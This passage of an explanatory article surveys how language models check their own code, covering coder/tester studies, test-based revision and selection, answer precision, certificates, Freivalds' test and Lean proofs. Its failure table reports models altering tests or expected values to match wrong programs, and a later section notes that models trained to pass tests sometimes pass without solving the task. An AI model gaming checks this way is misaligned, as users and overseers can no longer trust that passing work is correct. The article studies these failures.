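- All 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 35 of them, the checker counted skipped tests as passed. Another treated a browser that failed to start as a successful check, and one gave different verdicts on the same solution.
- Five function-calling tasks, whose answer keys conflicted with the stated rules about when a solver could leave out a default value.
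- Three tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which the checker misread the test output and could give full credit to a change that did nothing.

People had used these benchmarks to compare leading models, which shows that writing a reliable checker is hard for human experts too. The audit can't guarantee that every remaining label is right, because a checker and a label can agree and both be wrong.

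### The best programmer and the best tester

Benchmarks for checking and benchmarks for solving usually contain different tasks, so they can't show whether one model is good at both. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured both skills on the same 17 tasks. The tasks come from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. It divides the structure into a *mesh* of small pieces and solves equations that link them. Good tests are important because a mistake in a finite element program often produces a believable number.

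Fifteen models attempted each task five times in each of two roles, without running any code. As programmers, they wrote a function from a detailed specification, and Hamdi and colleagues compared its output with a reference program's. As testers, they wrote tests for the function. A test counted as successful only if the reference program passed it and all the faulty programs prepared for it failed.

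| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |

The models ranked differently at programming and testing, which shows that the skills are separate. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer of the 15 models, but only about half of its tests worked. GPT-5.6 Luna was the third-best tester, though it wrote a correct program only about half the time. The percentages in the two columns measure different things, so a model with 80% in both isn't necessarily equally good at both.

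Individual tasks show the same thing. In one version of a task about bending a thin plate, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. In a task about the formulas for a particular triangular piece of mesh, all its tests succeeded, but only two of its five programs were correct.

### What running code gained and lost

Six of the models then tried the programming tasks again with the ability to run code and revise it. They did so in SimpleAgent, a minimal program that Hamdi and colleagues wrote, and in OpenHands, an established tool with many more features. With six models and 17 tasks, there were 102 combinations for each:

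| Change from writing the program in one go | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once, after no successes before | 10 | 9 |
| Solved more often than before | 31 | 22 |
| Solved less often than before | 11 | 13 |
| Never solved, after at least one success before | 1 | 5 |

The remaining combinations didn't change. Overall, all six models wrote correct programs more often with SimpleAgent. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved the most, from 32.9% to 65.9%, while Claude Opus 5 rose from 78.8% to 85.9%. Results with OpenHands were less consistent, and Kimi K3 fell from 62.4% to 52.9%.

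Some losses occurred because the model ran out of tokens. Kimi K3 had solved one task in all five attempts without running code, but in OpenHands it used up its token budget all five times and never submitted anything. In total, 83 of the 510 attempts in OpenHands ran out of tokens or time, compared with 9 of 510 in SimpleAgent. Other losses are harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct programs to none on a task about vibrations in a solid object, even though it submitted a program every time.

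Running code also improved consistency less than it improved the chance of occasional success. With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance of at least one success rose from 70.6% to 80.6%, while the chance of three successes stayed at about 38%. A higher chance of at least one success is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the three programs is correct.

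### Six ways in which self-checking failed

The six models submitted 926 programs in these two settings, and 249 of them were wrong. SimpleAgent accepts a program only if the model has run some code and the latest run ended with return code 0. All 146 wrong programs submitted through it met that condition.

Hamdi and colleagues examined how the models had checked the 249 wrong programs and found six kinds of failure. A program can have more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

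| What went wrong | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for solid objects only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
| The tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and the right response to rigid movement as proof that its program was correct. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
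| The tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. The program failed four of five official checks. |
| The model changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. |
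| The model changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a calculation of permanent deformation after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative total, which is impossible. |
| The tests allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

The two most common failures occurred together in 55% of the cases. Checking a general property can be useful, but many wrong programs also have that property.

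Shared errors appeared in more than a quarter of the cases, but overly narrow tests were far more common. One likely reason is that each task came with a long, exact specification, which is harder to misread than an ordinary question. Shared errors could make up a larger share when the question is vaguer.

All 249 programs were failures, so these percentages don't show how often self-checking fails overall. Hamdi and colleagues didn't analyse the 677 correct programs in the same way. Many of those may have had equally narrow tests, in which case narrow testing would be a poor sign that a program is wrong. The percentages also depend on other models' judgment. Three models classified each case using a written guide, but they all agreed on only 104 cases. GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145.

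### A separate tester

These failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try using separate models for coding and testing. A coder writes the program, and a tester writes tests from the specification. The tester can run the program but can't read its source code or the coder's conversation, so it has no faulty code to imitate. It keeps its tests from one version of the program to the next and sends the coder written comments and the names of the tests that failed. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when every test passes, so the coder can't change the program after the last test.

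In one task about a rubber-like material, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the code and GPT-6 Astra tested it. The results of Fable's first version differed from a known exact solution by only about 10⁻¹¹, but the code failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which used other loads and meshes. After one correction, it still failed four. Astra then shifted the object's whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an error in a derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the official checks. Tests of a general property, like the one that exposed the last error, can therefore catch some mistakes that comparison with one exact solution misses.

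This table compares the pairs with the same models writing a program in one go:

| Who wrote and tested the program | Correct programs | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, without running code | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, without running code | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 92.9% | 88.8% |

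Astra as coder with Fable as tester had the best result in the study, with 79 correct programs out of 85, against 75 for the other pair. This is surprising because Astra was by far the better tester when neither model ran code. Writing a good test in one attempt may be a different skill from probing a program over many rounds. The difference between the pairs is also small enough that chance could explain it.

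The experiment didn't test Fable or Astra working alone with the ability to run and revise its code, so the gain could come from the separate tester, from running code, or from the extra tokens. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend comparing a pair with a single model on the same budget. The testers' approval also didn't guarantee that a program was correct, since 16 of the 170 programs they approved across both pairs were wrong.

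## Revising and selecting answers by test results

A language model that runs code can revise a program that fails a test, or write many programs and keep one that passes. Both methods often raise the share of questions answered correctly. They also make a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct, because the model kept searching until it found one that passed.

### Two procedures

Revising works like this:

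1. The model writes a program and, if nobody has supplied tests, writes those too.
2. An interpreter runs the program on the tests.
3. If every test passes, the model submits the program.
4. If a test fails, the model reads the input, the expected output and the actual output, writes a new version, and goes back to step 2 until it runs out of attempts.

In selection, the model writes each program from the question alone, without access to its earlier attempts. The surrounding software runs each program on the tests. It either keeps the first one that passes or collects a fixed number and picks the one with the best results.

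A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program when revising, or to discard it when selecting. Suppose the model has written a correct coin program, along with the faulty test that expects 3 for a total of 3 cents. The program prints 2. If the model is revising, it is told that the program should have printed 3. It can satisfy the test by swapping the two `for` lines, but the program then prints 128 for 10 cents. If the model is selecting, the correct program stays unchanged but fails the test, and any program that counts sequences will be kept instead.

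### What checking added to GPT-4's score

An early result made self-checking look very powerful. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve the problems in MATH with a code interpreter and then to verify each answer with more code. The model marked the answer true, false or uncertain, and revised it if the mark was "false". They reported a rise in accuracy from 53.9% to 84.3%, but three separate changes contributed to it:

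| Method | Accuracy on MATH | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, without code | 53.9% | |
| GPT-4 with a code interpreter | 69.7% | 15.8 |
| The same, with a request to verify the answer in code | 73.5% | 3.9 |
| The same, with a weighted vote among 16 solutions | 84.3% | 10.8 |

The checking step by itself added less than 4 points. The code mattered, since asking the model to verify its answer in words lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. The gain also varied by subject and was 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry. Checking also contributed to the result in the last row, because the vote gave more weight to solutions that the model had marked "true".

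Answers marked "true" were right 95.9% of the time on average, compared with about 74% of all answers, so their odds of being correct were about eight times higher. Some of this difference may only reflect the difficulty of the problems, since answers are probably easier for a model to confirm on problems it was likely to get right anyway.

### More attempts, more solutions

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made a strong early case for selection. It distinguished how often at least one attempt is right (*coverage*) from how often the correct attempt can be picked out. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o, in the same software,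 solved 24% for $39.

These figures count a task as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. The same tests were therefore used to select the answer and to grade it, and a developer with a new bug has no such tests. On mathematics problems, where Brown and colleagues had no automatic check for selecting answers, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. Llama-3-8B found the right answer at least once for 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. But when the answer was selected by majority vote, or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose over that range only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

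The same caution applies to *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026), which let three small models retry up to five times until their programs passed the tests. Accuracy rose by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench, but the tests that stopped the retries appear to be the ones that graded the result, so a large gain is unsurprising. When the models instead retried because an internal signal suggested uncertainty, accuracy fell in five of six configurations. Retrying needs a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because with a weak signal models replace good answers with bad ones.

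Models can also learn to check their answers without being specifically asked. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to combine written reasoning with code, and its average accuracy on 37 test tasks rose from 44.1% to 72.4%. In one puzzle, the model had to rearrange stacks of blocks. Its first search program ran out of time, so it wrote a faster one, then a third that replayed the moves and confirmed that they reached the goal. This is a good check because it tests the answer against the puzzle's rules instead of repeating the search. But the 28-point gain reflects everything the model learned in training, so it doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

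### When a wrong test spoils a correct program

Revision becomes riskier when the model writes its own tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured this by giving four models two rounds of revision, once with trusted tests from the benchmark and once with ten tests that the model had written for each problem. This table shows accuracy on HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with many extra tests:

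| Model | First program | Revised with trusted tests | Revised with its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

Trusted tests improved every model's results, while self-written tests made them worse. GPT-4o's expected outputs were right 89.8% of the time, but all ten outputs for a problem were right in only 59.2% of problems. One wrong test is enough to fail a correct program, so about 40% of correct programs would fail at least one test. For the weakest model, all ten outputs were right in only 44.5% of problems.

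A little algebra shows when a round of revision helps. Let *p* be the chance that the current program is correct, *t* the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. Suppose that revision repairs a wrong program with probability *a* and breaks a correct one with probability *b*. One round then changes the expected accuracy by

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*a* − *p*(1 − *t*)*b*.

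The first term represents wrong programs that fail the tests and that the model repairs, and the second represents correct programs that fail the tests and that the model breaks. With *t* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, a round of revision lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points if 90% of the programs start out correct, but raises it by 11.4 points if only 30% do.

This fits the results on harder problems. On the medium problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.0% after two rounds in which it was told only that its program had failed. On HumanEval+, the same procedure lowered its accuracy from 87.8% to 86.6%. Chen, Tao and colleagues explain the difference in the same way: when most programs are wrong, a failed test is more likely to be justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, gained only a little on the medium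 problems and lost as much on the easy ones.

More detailed feedback often made things worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended at 86.6% on HumanEval+ when it was told only that a test had failed, compared with 79.3% when it also saw the expected and actual outputs. If the expected output is wrong, the model has a specific wrong result to revise toward. The researchers also showed the models the values inside the running program, without an expected output or a pass/fail result. This avoided most of the losses, but the gains were small. GPT-4o went from 76.5% to 79.1% on MBPP+, for example, while Llama 3 fell from 71.2% to 69.6%.

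All four of those models are old. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 182 more recent LiveCodeBench problems and found that false complaints were still very common. TextGrad, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own programs, led the model to complain about a correct program on 113 problems. Accuracy still rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, so GPT-5.2 must often have kept a correct program correct despite the complaint, which means *b* in the formula was small. Another method, ConTested, produced false complaints on fewer problems (105), but accuracy fell to 55.6%. The number of false complaints is therefore a poor measure of the damage unless we also know how the model responds to them.

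Dong and colleagues' own method tries to determine which tests are reliable. It asks the model for ten simple, slow programs for the same problem and runs them on hundreds of random inputs. A statistical model then estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement among their outputs. If the highest estimate is at least 95%, the method uses that program's outputs as the expected outputs for the tests. Otherwise, it uses only the public tests that come with the problem. The number of problems with false alarms fell to 14 and accuracy rose to 72.8%, with most of the improvement on medium and hard problems.

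GPT-5.2 may have seen these problems in training because they were published before its knowledge cutoff, but two older models that couldn't have seen them also gained about 5 points each. The method's estimates weren't always reliable, since programs from one model can share a misreading of the problem and so agree on a wrong answer. The reference programs it adopted were correct 88.5% of the time for GPT-5.2 but only about half the time for Llama 3.1 8B.

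In larger projects, agents don't always use tests to decide whether their code is correct. Chen and Peng (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified. The models' test files had many more lines that printed a value than lines that checked one. Printing lets an agent see what the program does without having to predict the correct output, which it might get wrong. GPT-5.2 rarely wrote new test files, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as the best model. However, *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that repairs reported bugs, found that generated tests substantially improved the system's repairs, even though a fair number of the tests were faulty.

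### What feedback can't supply

Suppose that a model could revise as often as it liked. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, argue that under certain assumptions its accuracy after *T* rounds should be roughly

best possible accuracy − Δ − *c*/√*T*.

The last term, in which *c* is a constant, covers what the model can learn by running code, such as how a library behaves. It shrinks as the rounds go on. Δ covers what the task description left open, such as whether the order of the coins matters, and running code cannot reduce it.

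Menet and colleagues estimated Δ by letting a model revise with the benchmark's own tests and then with tests it had written, and comparing the final scores:

| Tasks | Gap between trusted and self-written tests |
|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard, which uses many external libraries | 30.7 points |
| Quantum programming | 16.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.3 points |
| LeetCode puzzles | about 0 |

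On the LeetCode tasks, the model did about as well with its own tests as with the official ones. The descriptions of those tasks usually include worked examples, which settle many ambiguities. When the researchers added examples and a description of the official test to the quantum tasks, the gain from revising rose from 3.2 to 7.1 points.

The gaps probably make the task descriptions look more ambiguous than they are. The trusted tests were also used to grade the programs, so a model that revised with them had already seen the tests it would be graded on. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1, given the same task descriptions, improved a lot with trusted tests but hardly at all with their own. If Δ came only from the descriptions, it should have been similar for every model, so some of it must come from how well each model writes tests.

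If a model's later programs keep behaving differently, the description may be unclear, and the model could ask the user what they meant. Estimates of the gaps based on this disagreement were 27.1 points for BigCodeBench-Hard and 11.7 for the quantum tasks, somewhat below the measured gaps. Such an estimate would miss questions that the model misreads the same way every time.

The same study found a way to make selection less sensitive to bad tests. GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each quantum task. A program picked at random was right 42.0% of the time. Picking the program that passed the most test sets in full raised this to 48.5%, and picking the one that passed the largest average share of tests raised it to 54.1%. Under the second rule, a single wrong test slightly lowers a correct program's score instead of failing it on the whole set.

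### The precision of accepted answers

Selection leaves a different question for whoever receives the result. Given that an answer passed, how likely is it to be right? Keep the same letters, with *p* now the chance that a single attempt is correct. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The precision of accepted answers is therefore

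*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A fairly good check might pass 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones (*t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.1). On an easy problem, where 90% of attempts are correct (*p* = 0.9), its precision is 98.8%. On a hard problem, where 5% are correct (*p* = 0.05), its precision is only a third, because wrong attempts are so common that the 10% that pass outnumber the passing correct ones two to one.

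Retrying on one problem doesn't change this, assuming that the attempts are independent and the check stays the same. Let *r* be the chance that the check rejects an attempt. The probability that the first acceptance comes on try *k* is *r*ᵏ⁻¹*pt* for a correct answer and *r*ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)*f* for a wrong one. The factor *r*ᵏ⁻¹ cancels in the ratio of the two, so an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whichever try it comes on. Further tries only make it more likely that some answer is accepted.

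Across many problems, the picture is less comfortable. Suppose that half the problems are easy and half are hard, with the values above, and the software stops at the first accepted answer:

| Tries allowed | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | No answer | Precision of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.1% | 5.3% | 49.6% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 9.4% | 37.7% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 18.5% | 23.2% | 76.0% |
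| 10 | 62.5% | 26.7% | 10.7% | 70.0% |
| Unlimited | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 66.1% |

Retrying raises the share of problems answered correctly from 45% to 66%, but it also raises the share answered wrongly from 5% to 34%. Nearly all the easy problems get an accepted answer within two tries, so later acceptances come almost entirely from hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. Answers accepted on the first try are right 90% of the time, compared with 42% for those accepted on the third, even though both passed the same check. Someone who sees only the final answer and the passing test can't tell which try produced the answer, so the record should include the number of tries.

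Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, two tries are best in this example, and five are hardly better than one. If it does four times as much harm, the software should stop after one try. If wrong answers do no harm, perhaps because a person will check every answer, there is no reason to stop.

### The limits of resampling

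Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then judged their correctness with the much larger HumanEval+ test set. Much as in the example, the problems were sharply divided by difficulty. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and false acceptances were more common on the rest. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined in detail, even when attempts carried no penalty.

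Weaker models also had more false acceptances, which limits the accuracy they can reach by retrying. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than the precision of a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't match it however many attempts it makes. In the example above, unlimited retries reach 66%, so a model that gets 70% of the problems right in one attempt would still be more accurate. For this reason, several of the models in the study couldn't match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

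The study is limited by its short problems and old models, and some of the "wrong" programs failed only because the task didn't say how to handle an unusual input. False acceptances rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. They used tests written by people, so the study doesn't show what happens when a model writes them.

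Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and tried to manage it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false acceptances on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests. It treats retrying as a budgeting decision, in which one first measures the check's errors and then decides how many attempts to generate, from which models, and how strict to make the check. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical conclusion, that the result depends jointly on the check's errors and on how well the model's attempts cover the good answers.

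A better check raises the ceiling. *T1* (2025) proves for a simplified case that choosing the best of several answers becomes more accurate when the check rejects more of the wrong ones, and argues that running code can serve as such a filter. In the mixed example, cutting *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the precision under unlimited retries from 66% to 92%. If *f* is zero, as it is for a proof checker judging a formal proof, every accepted answer is right and the only drawback of retrying is the time it takes.

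### Training on answers that passed

Developers also train models on accepted answers, so models can learn from wrong answers that passed the tests. Models trained or pushed to pass tests sometimes pass them without solving the task.

A model's misunderstanding can also survive training when its own programs produce the answer key. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, to misread "at most *n*" as "fewer than *n*". The model then wrote its own tasks and programs, and the researchers ran those programs to produce an answer key. They trained the model on those of its later answers that matched the key. In one round they audited, the key contained the misreading on all 431 tasks they could check. After three rounds of training, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time on questions that exposed the error.

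When a copy of the model without the misreading wrote the programs for the key, the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58% in three rounds. That is close to a best case, because the researchers knew that the copy didn't share the error, which nobody can be sure of in practice. The correction also introduced a new mistake. When the limit itself wasn't in the list, the retrained model increasingly counted the next number above it, although it had handled such lists correctly with the old misreading. The model's own tasks had almost never included such lists, so neither key could do much to correct the mistake.

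## Certificates and machine-checked proofs

A model's tests are weak evidence if the answer and the tests can share a mistake. Some checks avoid this weakness by rejecting every wrong answer, or nearly every one, no matter who wrote it or what went wrong.

### Evidence that comes with the answer

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole presented the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1:

147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

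Cole took years to find the factors, but anyone can check them with one multiplication. The factors are a *certificate*, extra data supplied with an answer that lets a short program confirm that answer. If a model proposes wrong factors, their product won't match the original number, whether the error came from a misreading, a bug or a guess. The check doesn't use the program that found the factors, so it works even if that program is unreliable.

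Substitution works the same way. If a model's answer to *x*³ − 2*x* − 21 = 0 is *x* = 3, a reader can substitute it and get 27 − 6 − 21 = 0. The model that solved a block-stacking puzzle and then replayed its moves was also checking a certificate, because replaying the moves shows whether they reach the goal.

A certificate supports only the claim it was made for. Cole's multiplication shows that the two numbers are factors of 2^67 − 1, but not that they are prime. Substituting 3 into an equation can show that 3 is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

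### At least ten, and no more than ten

The same limit applies to the coin question. Suppose a model lists ten collections of coins. A short program can confirm that each is worth 10 cents and that no two are the same. This proves that there are at least ten such collections, but it can't rule out an eleventh.

Showing that there are exactly ten ways to make 10 cents from 1-cent, 2-cent and 5-cent coins takes an argument. There can be at most two 5-cent coins. With none, there can be zero to five 2-cent coins, which gives six possibilities. With one, 5 cents remain, so there can be zero, one or two 2-cent coins, which gives three. With two, nothing remains, which gives one. The 1-cent coins always make up the difference, so the total is ten. A program could also try all 198 combinations of up to ten 1-cent, five 2-cent and two 5-cent coins, but someone still has to argue that these limits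 leave nothing out.

Many practical questions have this imbalance. Finding a 500-kilometre delivery route proves that a route that short exists, but doesn't prove that there is no shorter one.

Sometimes a clever certificate covers the harder half too. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. Dividing shows that 21 goes into both numbers, and this equation shows that nothing larger does:

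21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071.

Any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides 7 × 462 − 3 × 1071, which equals 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The extended Euclidean algorithm produces the coefficients 7 and −3 along with the greatest common divisor.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) collects many methods for producing answers that can be checked. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a witness *w*. A simple checker accepts the three only if *w* proves that *y* is right for *x*. For example, an algorithm might decide whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. If the answer is yes, the witness is such a drawing. If it is no, the witness is a part of the network that contains one of two small patterns known to make such a drawing impossible. Either way, a user who checks the witness can trust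 the answer without trusting the program, which could still be wrong about other networks.

### Questioning a program about its answer

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had proposed a more general idea, the *program checker*, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). A checker receives an input and a program's output for it, and may also run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost certainly accepts the output. If this output is wrong, the checker almost certainly rejects it. If the output is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it, because its purpose is to confirm one output and not the whole program.

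Their checker for comparing networks shows how this can confirm a "no" without a certificate. Suppose a program reports that two networks, *G* and *H*, are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches *G*. If the networks are different, a correct program can always tell which one the checker picked. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about the choice, and the program's answer is right only half the time. A false "no" therefore passes 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

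### Freivalds' test

Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar test in the 1970s for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of two *n*-by-*n* matrices *A* and *B*. Checking this by multiplying *A* and *B* again takes about *n*³ multiplications by the school method. Freivalds' test picks a column *r* of random zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This needs only three products of a matrix and a column, or about 3*n*² multiplications.

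Here is a small case with one wrong entry:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], claimed *C* = [19 22; 43 51].

Semicolons separate the rows. The last entry should be 50. There are four possible columns:

| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

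Half of the columns expose the error, and for any wrong *C* at least half will. Let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The test misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. Once every entry of *r* except the *j*th has been chosen at random, the *i*th entry of *Dr* will be some number *s* if the *j*th entry of *r* is 0, and *s* + *d* if it is 1. These two numbers differ, so at most one is zero, and the test catches the error with probability at least one half. A wrong *C* passes *k* independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ.

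With *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the full multiplication. Mathematicians have known of methods with an exponent below 3 since 1969. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists a result by an OpenAI model with an exponent of at most 9/4, but *n* to the power 9/4 still grows faster than *n*².

The bound holds for every wrong matrix, whichever mistakes a model tends to make, and a correct matrix always passes. No set of self-generated tests has a guarantee like this. Even if only one claimed product in a thousand were correct, 99.9% of those that passed 20 rounds would be correct.

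Whoever produces *C* must not know *r* in advance, because it is easy to construct a wrong matrix that passes the check for a known *r*. The arithmetic must also be exact, since rounding can make *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when *C* is right.

### Why no program can judge every program

All of these checks confirm single outputs. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it is correct on all inputs. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem is that no procedure can correctly decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack.

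Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program counts coin collections correctly. For any program *Q*, we could write a new program that first runs *Q*, ignores its output, and then counts the collections correctly. The new program is a correct coin counter if *Q* eventually stops, but it never prints anything if *Q* runs forever. Applying the procedure to the new program would therefore tell us whether *Q* stops, which Turing's result rules out. This result also applies to methods that read the code, whereas Howden's theorem was about finite sets of tests.

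Rice's theorem means that no single method will give the right verdict on every program, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program is correct. A *proof checker* avoids the theorem's limit because it doesn't have to find the proof. It only checks whether each step of a finished proof follows from the rules, which a program can always do. If nobody supplies a proof, whether the program is correct remains an open question, and failing to find one doesn't show that the program is wrong.

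### A coin proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write both programs and proofs. Here is the argument that there are no more than ten collections:

```
theorem at_most_ten (a b c : Nat) (h : a + 2*b + 5*c = 10) :
    (c = 0 ∧ b ≤ 5) ∨ (c = 1 ∧ b ≤ 2) ∨ (c = 2 ∧ b = 0) := by
  omega
```

The letters `a`, `b` and `c` stand for the numbers of 1-, 2- and 5-cent coins, and `Nat` means they are whole numbers from 0 upwards. The assumption `h` is that the coins are worth 10 cents. The second line is the conclusion, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". It allows six pairs of `b` and `c` when `c` is 0, three when `c` is 1, and one when `c` is 2. Each pair determines `a`, so there are at most ten collections.

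The proof is the single word `omega`, which runs a procedure that searches for proofs about whole-number arithmetic. When it succeeds, it produces a detailed proof in which each step applies one of Lean's basic rules. A fairly small program, the *kernel*, then checks every step. If `omega` had a bug and produced an invalid step, the kernel would reject the proof. If someone changed `b ≤ 5` to `b ≤ 4`, no valid proof would exist, because five 2-cent coins are also worth 10 cents.

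A language model can take the place of `omega`. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models particularly well, because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if they "hallucinate nonsense". The model can therefore retry any number of times.

### What a reader still has to trust

An accepted proof depends on the kernel, the axioms and the statement.

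A bug in the kernel could cause it to accept a false theorem. The kernel is small enough for experts to study, and other programmers have written separate kernels for Lean, so anyone can check the same proof with several of them. An invalid proof would then have to trigger a bug in each one to be accepted by all of them.

An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most Lean proofs use only three standard axioms, which mathematicians routinely accept. But anyone can add more, and an axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement provable. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which fills any gap in a proof until the author returns to it. Added axioms and unfinished proofs are easy to find, because a Lean command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`.

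Proofs about more complicated subjects need more assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation assessed Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly on a RISC-V processor. Besides the correctness of Lean's kernel, the proofs depended on the assumptions that memory behaves consistently, that certain lookup tables are correct, and that the developers had accurately translated the official description of the processor.

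The statement is usually the hardest part to check, because the kernel has no access to the question. A model that took "collections" to mean sequences could define sequences in Lean and correctly prove that there are 128 of them, and the kernel would accept the proof. Readers also have to check every definition the statement uses, because some of Lean's definitions differ from everyday usage. For example, 3 − 5 is 0 for numbers of type `Nat`, and dividing by zero gives 0.

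Reading a statement is still much less work than reading a proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes a release that lists the exact Lean statement of each of its twelve main results and the axioms used. Someone who wants to check the translation can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

### Mathematics that Lean has checked

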